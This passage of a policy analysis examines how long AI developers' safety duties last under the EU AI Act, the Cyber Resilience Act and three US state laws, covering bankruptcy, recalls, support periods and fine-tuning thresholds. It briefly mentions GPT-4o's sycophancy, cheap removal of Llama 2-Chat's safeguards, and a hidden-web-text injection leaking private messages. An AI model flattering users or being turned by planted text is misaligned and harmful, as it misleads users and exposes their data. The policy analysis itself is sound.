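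If an AI developer went bankrupt, its model weights would probably be among its most valuable remaining assets, and the people running the sale would have a duty to creditors. A buyer would not normally be bound by a voluntary safety policy that the old company could have changed at any time. The 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe is a partial precedent. Its customers' DNA records were part of the sale, and the eventual buyer agreed to honour the existing privacy policy. US bankruptcy law also provides for an ombudsman to examine how such a sale affects customers' privacy, but model weights have no equivalent protection.

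A hosted model could also outlast its developer's control if the developer went out of business. Amazon, Google and the Pentagon have all run Claude on systems that Anthropic did not operate. If Anthropic closed two years after releasing a model and a partner kept running it for two more, L − C would be two years. The partner could still switch the model off, but there might be nobody left who knew how to retrain it or had been watching for faults.

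A developer could prepare for its own failure while it is still solvent. Its contracts with cloud companies could require them to stop serving a model, or to take over monitoring it, if the developer fails. It could also name an outside body to hold the weights and the safety records, and set aside enough money to pay for both.

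## The EU AI Act and US state laws: review cycles and older models

Anthropic can publish a new safety policy on the day it takes effect. A law takes much longer to change. Developers therefore cannot drop it when it becomes inconvenient, but it can fall behind the models it covers. The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and moved several dates. California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws for the largest developers.

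### Models and systems already on the market

The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model, such as GPT-4o or Llama, can do many tasks and be built into many products. An AI system is the product people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The strictest rules for systems cover "high-risk" ones. These include many systems used in hiring, education and policing, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices.

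The Act treats AI already in use differently depending on its type. The dates below come from the amending regulation and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended Article 111.

| Already on the market | Released before | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| System that generates text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark its output as artificial by 2 December 2026 |
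| High-risk system in a listed use, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Comply only if its design changes significantly |
| High-risk system in a regulated product | 2 August 2028 | Comply only if its design changes significantly |
| High-risk system intended for public authorities | Same dates as above | Comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |

Some general-purpose models will avoid almost all of the duties because most of their use will end before the two-year grace period does. GPT-4o's last main API snapshots, for example, are due to shut down more than six months before the deadline. Some fine-tuned versions on Microsoft's cloud will run past it, so some duties may still apply, but most use of the model will have ended. An open model released at the same time as GPT-4o will still be available then.

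Providers of older models may also have less to do. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), they need not retrain a model, or make it "unlearn" data, if doing so is technically or economically infeasible and they justify this in their documentation. This is reasonable, since a company may no longer have the data or staff it used in 2023. It also means a model can comply with the Act in 2027 with its weights unchanged.

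High-risk systems get a much broader exemption. Suppose a company sells the first copy of a hiring program in November 2027, a month before the rules apply. According to the European Union's amendments, later copies of the same type and model share the exemption as long as the design doesn't change. The company could sell the program to new customers in 2032 without meeting the high-risk rules. If it redesigned the program to make it fairer, it would have to meet all of them, so it has a reason to keep the old design.

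The July amendments also enlarged this exempt group by postponing the rules for listed uses, such as hiring, by 16 months from 2 August 2026. The EU delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A program first sold in September 2026 would have had to comply under the original dates, but now it may never have to unless its maker changes it or intended it for public authorities.

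The Act's outright bans apply to systems of any age. Since 2 December 2026 they have covered systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it releases a system intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably makes it and lacks reasonable safeguards. For an open release, the regulation requires only that later corrections be reasonable given how the provider distributed the system.

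An organisation that uses an older system for this purpose also breaks the ban. However, the European Commission's *Article 3* defines "deployer" to exclude people using AI in a personal, non-professional activity. Someone privately misusing a saved copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 would therefore fall outside this ban, but might still break criminal law.

### Duties that last as long as the product

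Article 72 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how it performs throughout its lifetime. The Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. If a hospital uses a system for 12 years, the provider could therefore discard the documentation while the system is still running.

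Among general-purpose models, the Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most heavily. Systemic risks come with the abilities of the most advanced models and could affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of such models must assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

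In its guidelines on these duties, the European Commission (2025) says providers must assess systemic risks continuously throughout a model's lifecycle. It defines the lifecycle as running from the start of the main training run through the model's "development, market availability, and use". For an open model, the duty therefore lasts for the whole deployment lifetime, L, long after the period of control, C, has ended.

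The guidelines also say that the level of ability that counts as "most advanced" is expected to rise. If the Commission has individually designated a model as posing systemic risk, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, citing new reasons. The provider of a model that newer ones have overtaken might then be released from its heaviest duties while people still use the model. This reasoning resembles the marginal-risk argument for gpt-oss and has the same weakness.

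The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show they comply, is more specific than "continuously" about how often providers must write things down. Its safety chapter requires two main documents: a framework that sets out how a company manages systemic risk in general, and a model report that explains why the risks of a particular model are acceptable. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list both among the documents that providers submit to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

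The safety chapter sets these intervals:

- **Framework:** the provider assesses whether it is still adequate at least every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to think it has become inadequate.
- **Model report:** the provider updates it at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market.
- **Serious incidents:** the provider sends a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

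The six-month rule has an exception for a model that has not changed since the last report. Published weights do not change, so the provider of an open model can often use this exception. The provider also does not have to make six-monthly updates for a model that its own newer models have clearly surpassed.

A separate rule partly closes this gap. The provider must update the report whenever it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk, such as new tools that make the model more capable. This rule could bring the most important changes into the report, but only if someone at the company is still following what people do with an old model, whereas a fixed review date would require the company to check.

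### When someone who changes a model becomes responsible for it

Most people who fine-tune a model do not become its legal provider. The European Commission says they become the provider only if their changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it sets the threshold at changes that take more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the changes would have to take more than 10²⁵ operations.

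If the person changing the model does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

The Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the one-third test, and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Researchers stripped the safety features from Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200, which would have put them far below the threshold. The amount of computing used is a fair measure of how much new material someone has taught a model, but a poor measure of how dangerous they have made it. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that a fine-tune below it had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives little sign that it plans to, since it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional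 cases and mentions the one-third test.

Above the threshold, a modifier's duties normally cover only the modification, such as documenting the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full systemic-risk duties for the modified model. The Commission explains that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect the risk. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, including the ordinary fine-tuning that often weakens safeguards. If so, Meta has something close to a limited duty under EU law for Llama's derivatives, at least for Llama models large enough to count as having systemic risk.

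The one-third test does not apply to the original provider's own changes. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that any further development by the provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and "never a new model". The provider must therefore keep its assessment up to date through every later version. A version released in 2026 may also keep the August 2027 deadline if it is built on a training run whose first model went on sale before August 2025.

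The rules for high-risk systems depend on what a product does, not on how much computing went into it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its own name on it or substantially modifies it. The accountancy firm that fine-tuned Llama to answer tax questions would probably have few duties under the Act. If it sold a fine-tuned Llama for ranking job applicants, it would normally be the provider of a high-risk system.

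### What open-source developers do not have to do

The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from writing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. Those outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. All of them must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

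To qualify, a provider must publish information about the model's architecture and use as well as the weights, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research, or if it requires companies with very many users to ask for separate permission. Llama's licence has contained such a requirement for large companies, so those models do not appear to qualify. The provider also must not make money from access, for example by offering the model only on a website that carries advertising.

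The guidelines allow a provider to verify users' identities if it does not discriminate unfairly, and to ban uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. Özcan and colleagues suggest giving weights only to verified users with approved purposes, but this would be harder to fit within the guidelines because an open-source licence must generally allow any purpose.

The exemptions make sense for a small model, since anyone can examine the weights and a volunteer project may have no staff to maintain documents for years. But they also free the provider from keeping records of how it trained and tested the model. If someone finds a fault in year six, the test results may no longer exist, even though the weights will.

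### Ordering a provider to recall a model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. *Article 93*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, uses the word "request", but another article allows fines for a provider that does not comply, which the Commission says can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission also says the AI Office will start with technical discussions and may use its formal powers if they are not enough.

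For a hosted model, such an order could work well. The provider would end access through its website and API, and the Commission could check whether it had done so. The Act sets no time limit for the discussions beforehand, so the correction time would depend mainly on how long they lasted.

An order could achieve much less for published weights. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so their meaning for models is uncertain. Withdrawing a system means trying to stop its further supply, while recalling it means trying to get it back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. Both definitions cover measures "aiming" at a result, so a provider that did everything it reasonably could might comply even if thousands of copies remained in use.

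The provider of an open model could delete its own download page, warn users and publish a safer replacement. Runway voluntarily deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and other people's copies took its place. The Commission's power covers providers, and under its guidelines the provider is the developer who uploads a model, not the site that hosts it. An order to the developer would therefore not require Hugging Face to remove copies that other people had uploaded.

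Long discussions between the Commission and a provider could even make an order less effective, because if news of them leaked, people could save copies in advance, as Civitai's users did before its ban. A quick order would still be worthwhile for a model released that week, before many people had downloaded it. If the model had been public for two years, the Commission would do more good by warning hosting sites and the companies that had built products on it.

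### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws mostly require developers to publish and report information. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties apply to developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

Such a developer must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish a report whenever it releases a new model of this size or substantially changes one. It must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is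 in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If it removes sensitive details from a published document, it must keep the full information for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires published frameworks, but allows only 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An earlier version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have required developers to keep their full safety protocols until five years after a model's deployment ended. A retention period that starts when use ends suits long-lived models better than California's fixed five years, although the developer of an open model would find it hard to know when use had ended.

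Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit could reveal that a company had stopped monitoring its older models, which a report written only at release could not.

SB 53 does not let California order a developer to withdraw a model, and it requires reports on individual models only at release or after a substantial change. If new tools make an unchanged model more dangerous, the developer might mention it in the next annual review of its framework, but the law does not require a new report on that model. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must consider every year whether the law's definitions of covered models and developers are still right, and recommend changes to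 the legislature.

### One open model and its legal dates

The EU reviews the AI Act more slowly. Under *Article 112*, the European Commission checks the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. It must report on some other parts of the Act by August 2028 and on the whole Act by August 2029, then repeat both reports every four years. By August 2031 it must also assess how well enforcement has worked.

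Suppose a company trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and published its weights on 1 July 2024. In the EU the model would be presumed to have systemic risk, but it would fall below SB 53's compute threshold. The table shows the model's age at each date. The dates for the main stages come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the rest come from the Act itself.

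| Date | Model's age | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | 1 month | The AI Act comes into force |
| 2 August 2025 | 1 year 1 month | Duties begin for new general-purpose models, but not for this one |
| 1 January 2026 | 1 year 6 months | SB 53 takes effect, but the model is below its threshold |
| 2 August 2026 | 2 years 1 month | The Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models |
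| 2 December 2026 | 2 years 5 months | New bans on abusive image systems cover products built on the model |
| 1 January 2027 | 2 years 6 months | The New York and Illinois laws take effect |
| 2 August 2027 | 3 years 1 month | The model's provider must comply with the AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | 3 years 5 months | High-risk rules begin for new systems in listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | 4 years 1 month | High-risk rules begin for regulated products; first four-yearly report on parts of the Act |
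| 2 August 2029 | 5 years 1 month | First review of the whole Act |
| 2 August 2030 | 6 years 1 month | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |
| 2 August 2031 | 7 years 1 month | Assessment of enforcement |
| 2 August 2033 | 9 years 1 month | Second review of the whole Act |

The provider has no duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models during the first three years. If the model's use follows the pattern seen among scientists, its period of heaviest use will end before August 2027. But if it keeps its users as well as the most durable of the older models that Trišović followed, it will still have many at the first full review.

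By the time the provider has to assess the model, it will have had no control over the copies for 37 months. To change the decision to publish, the assessment would have had to happen in June 2024, before the Act was in force.

### Is slow review a problem?

One objection to the EU's schedule is that it leaves too much uncovered for too long. If a serious gap in the Act appears just after the 2029 review, the next full review is four years away, and changing the law takes more time. The EU took about eight months to pass the Digital Omnibus after the Commission proposed it in November 2025, and more than three years to pass the original Act. If amendments take similar amounts of time, the text approved after one review might have to last from under five to more than seven years. By then providers would have released and retired several generations of models on their own servers, while open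 models from the start of the period could still be in use.

One argument for revising rules less often is that companies cannot comply with rules that keep changing. The maker of a medical device has to design it, test it and have it certified, and hospitals then expect to use it for years. The EU gave a similar reason for delaying the high-risk rules, saying they would cost far more to apply before the standards existed. Frequent revision also gives lobbyists more chances to weaken a law. The July amendments added new bans but also left many high-risk systems outside rules that would otherwise have covered them.

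The EU can also change the rules between scheduled reviews. The Digital Omnibus came three years before the first full review. The Commission can also adjust the 10²⁵ threshold without a new act of parliament, designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk after a warning from its scientific panel, and update its guidelines. If the Act requires continuous assessment and the Code of Practice sets the intervals, a provider can review a model every six months even when the law stays the same for four years.

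A four-year review cycle is therefore acceptable for the Act's general duties. It is harder to defend for the exemptions, because a provider has no reason to reassess something the law does not cover. The EU could keep its slow schedule and still fix the largest gap by giving every older high-risk system a compliance deadline, as it has for systems intended for public authorities. Employers and banks would then have until 2030, or a few years longer, to replace systems that nobody had checked against the high-risk rules.

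## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: a duty tied to expected use

The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) bases the length of a safety duty on how long people are likely to use a product. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, from baby monitors and routers to phone apps. Its main rules apply from 11 December 2027. Companies that sell these products in the EU will then have to keep fixing security faults in them throughout a support period.

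Lawmakers wrote the Act mainly for ordinary digital products, and it covers AI models only in part. It is still a useful example because it requires companies to estimate how long a product will be in use and to remain able to act for that long.

### How a maker sets the support period

A maker must estimate how long people will use its product, and must support the product for that long. The maker must consider what users can reasonably expect, the product's nature and purpose, and any other EU law on how long such products should last. It may also consider the support periods of competing products and of the main components it buys.

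The Act requires makers to provide security support for a product for at least five years, unless they expect people to use it for less time. For example, people might need a contact-tracing app only during a pandemic. Operating systems, routers and industrial controls often stay in use for more than five years, so their makers must plan to support them for longer.

The maker has to record its reasons for the support period it chose and tell buyers the month and year support will end. Some makers might choose a short period to save money, so a group of national authorities is meant to publish average support periods for each type of product. The European Commission can also set a minimum period for a product category. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

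Even a careful estimate can be too short, and the Act does not require longer support if people are still using a product. If OpenAI had supported GPT-2 for five years from its release in 2019, support would have ended in 2024, but many scientists were still using the model in 2025.

### Duties that outlast support

Some of the maker's duties can continue after the support period ends:

| Duty | How long it lasts |
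|---|---|
| Fix security faults | The support period |
| Keep each security update available | Ten years from its release, or the rest of the support period if longer |
| Keep the technical documentation | Ten years after the product goes on the market, or the support period if longer |
| Report faults that attackers are exploiting | No end date |

If a manufacturer releases an update in the last month of a five-year support period, users can still download it almost 15 years after the product went on sale. The documentation rule suits long-lived products better than the AI Act's fixed ten-year period.

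The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines. A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a fault, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The EU's platform for these reports is live, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the duty continues after support ends, so a maker may have to report an attack on a product it no longer has to repair.

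Makers must also report attacks on products that went on the market before December 2027. The other duties apply to those products only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of the Commission's non-binding guidance from July, explains that a version of a program enters the market only once, when its maker first supplies it. So a company could release a program in November 2027 and still sell that version in 2032 without having to support it. The AI Act leaves a similar gap for older high-risk systems.

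A maker that goes out of business has to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes. The Act doesn't require it to set aside money for repairs or find a successor. The Act encourages makers to consider releasing a product's source code when support ends, either to a company that will go on fixing the product or to the public. It would be risky for the provider of a hosted model to follow this advice by publishing the weights, because other people could then repair the model but nobody could withdraw it.

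Open-source software often has no seller, so the Act has lighter rules for "stewards". These are organisations, such as foundations, that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report attacks on software it helps to develop. It does not have to set a support period, and the authorities cannot fine it.

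### Which AI models the Act covers

Whether the Act covers a model depends largely on how people receive it. The Act applies to downloaded apps that contain a model and to connected devices such as talking toys. It generally does not apply to software that runs on a provider's servers and that people use only through a browser.

As an exception, the Act covers a remote service that an app or device needs to perform one of its functions, if the maker of the app or device designed the service or had it designed. ChatGPT's phone app can do little without the model on OpenAI's servers, so the Act probably covers the model when people use it through the app. If a toymaker buys access to another company's model through an API, the Act probably doesn't cover the model, because the toymaker is not responsible for its design.

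Published weights are harder to classify. The Act defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code". A March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) describes code as instructions, either in the form a processor executes or in a programming language. Weights are numbers that a program reads, so a file containing only weights may not count as software. But a court could decide that the weights are part of the program, since neither is much use without the other. The Commission may issue further guidance on how the Act fits with the AI Act, which could settle the question.

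The Act's reporting duties have applied to the AI products it covers since September 2026, and its remaining duties apply from December 2027, the same dates as for other products. If the product is also a high-risk AI system, meeting the Act's security requirements can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and cars because they have their own EU rules. It also excludes products made only for defence, so a European equivalent of Claude Gov would not be covered.

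The Act also covers only weaknesses that someone could exploit in a cyberattack. If hidden text on a web page can make a chatbot app reveal its user's private messages, the app probably has such a weakness. GPT-4o's sycophancy would not count. To cover harms like that, lawmakers would have to extend the duty from security to safety in general.

AI laws and proposals already include parts of a broader duty, such as the AI Act's monitoring requirement for high-risk systems, the record-keeping rule in an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, and the preparations O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023. None requires a developer to keep repairing a model for as long as the developer expects people to use it.

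### Supporting a hosted model

A provider could support a hosted model by watching for new faults, repairing or restricting the model when it finds one, and helping customers move before a shutdown. The provider would pay for this from subscriptions and API fees.

A model's support period would be easy to set because the provider decides when use ends. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, some subscription software counts as no longer in use once the subscription expires. A similar rule for models would not have to require providers to keep each one online for five years.

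The duty would matter more for what the provider had to do while the model was available. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's policy specifies which faults would oblige the company to withdraw a model. The Act requires makers to address security faults "without delay", which is stricter than either policy. Orrick adds that makers must check throughout the support period whether new threats call for different tests, rather than just repeating the same ones. A similar rule could benefit AI developers, who often test a model only with the tools available at its release.

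A programmer can often fix a security fault in ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, and the Act requires makers to release security fixes separately from new features where they can. Retraining an AI model may change many weights at once and alter behaviour unrelated to the fault, much as OpenAI accidentally made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Adding a filter or changing the system prompt is more like a software patch because it doesn't require retraining, but the underlying fault stays in the weights.

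### Supporting a model inside a device

The comparison with software works best for a model inside a device. Suppose a company sells a home robot that runs a small open model on its own chip, and expects people to use the robot for ten years. The company would send out repaired weights, better filters or adapters throughout that period. The Act generally requires security updates to be free, so the company would have to include their cost in the robot's price. Consumer products should normally install updates automatically unless the owner opts out, which would keep the correction time short.

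Under the Act, a maker must deal with security faults in every component of its product, including free components whose developers owe it nothing. It must also tell the component's developer about a fault and share any fix it has written. A robot maker with no experience of training models might not know how to repair one, but it would have to arrange eight more years of repairs if the model's developer stopped helping after two. It could avoid this by securing ten years of support before choosing the model.

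The robot's hardware would also limit how the company could fix the model. A safer successor might need more memory than the robot has, so the company would have to build in spare memory or keep repairing the old model. If the weights were fixed in the chip, as in Taalas's design, a serious repair would mean replacing the chip.

### Supporting published weights

A developer could support published weights by testing them regularly with new tools, warning hosting sites about faults and publishing a corrected version. Keeping that version online for ten years would cost little. Testing and retraining would cost much more, and most of the people who benefited would pay the developer nothing. Companies that sell products built on the model could share the cost, since they would need the repairs for their own customers.

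The comparison with software fails because a model's user may also be the attacker. The owner of a faulty router usually wants the update because it protects them from attackers. A person who uses a model to write malware has no reason to install a version with stronger safeguards. Even well-meaning owners may not want to update if they would have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new weights.

A published fix can also show attackers where the weakness was, as happened with the Firefox fixes. Some holders of old weights will never install a fix and would remain exposed.

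A support period therefore leaves C at about zero and does not shorten the planning horizon. It would mainly protect people who want a safe model and are willing to update it.

Even if weights count as software, the Act may require little from developers who give them away. It does not treat free open-source software as on the market unless the developer makes money from it, for example by using it to sell other services. According to Orrick, a company that offers both a free and a paid version has only the lighter duties of an open-source steward for the free one. Llama might not qualify for these lighter rules, however, because of its licence restrictions.

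The Cyber Resilience Act's treatment of modified products would suit fine-tunes better than the AI Act's does. Anyone who changes a product in a way that affects its required security or intended purpose, and then supplies it commercially, takes on the manufacturer's duties for the changed part, or for the whole product if the change affects the security of the whole. A similar test for models could cover a fine-tune that uses little compute but removes safeguards, which would fall far below the AI Act's one-third compute threshold.

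### Costs and side effects

Long support periods could be hard on small developers. A start-up might struggle to promise five years of repairs for its first model when it may not survive that long. CircleID's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Regime* criticises the existing Act for "unworkable mandates", even without a wider duty for AI. The Cybersecurity Coalition had raised concerns during the consultation but was more positive about the final guidance, saying the changes made routine security fixes less likely to create disproportionate work.

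The Act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, but they still have the same five-year minimum support period. Lawmakers could limit a support duty for AI models to large developers, as California and New York have done with the main duties in their AI laws.

A long support duty could also discourage open releases. A developer that expected to pay for ten years of repairs might decide not to publish its weights, and scientists would lose a model they could study and keep. Exempting every free model would avoid this but put the lightest duties on releases that nobody can undo. A better compromise would give large developers of open models duties like those of the Act's open-source software stewards and require regular retesting only for the most capable models. This would cost less than a full support duty and still give defenders some warning.

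Supporting old models could also keep people using them for longer, because customers might take continued repairs as a sign that a model was still safe. The staff who maintained old models would have less time for newer ones. The Act lets software makers stop fixing older versions if users can move to the latest one for free and without paying to adapt their hardware and software. Many business customers of AI models, like the Pentagon with Claude, could not switch without such costs.

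A support rule for models should therefore let a provider retire an old model after giving customers reasonable notice and help moving to a replacement. It should also accept withdrawing a model as a way to correct a problem, as the Act already does for products that don't meet its security requirements. Otherwise a provider might have to keep a dangerous model running because some customers had not finished replacing it.
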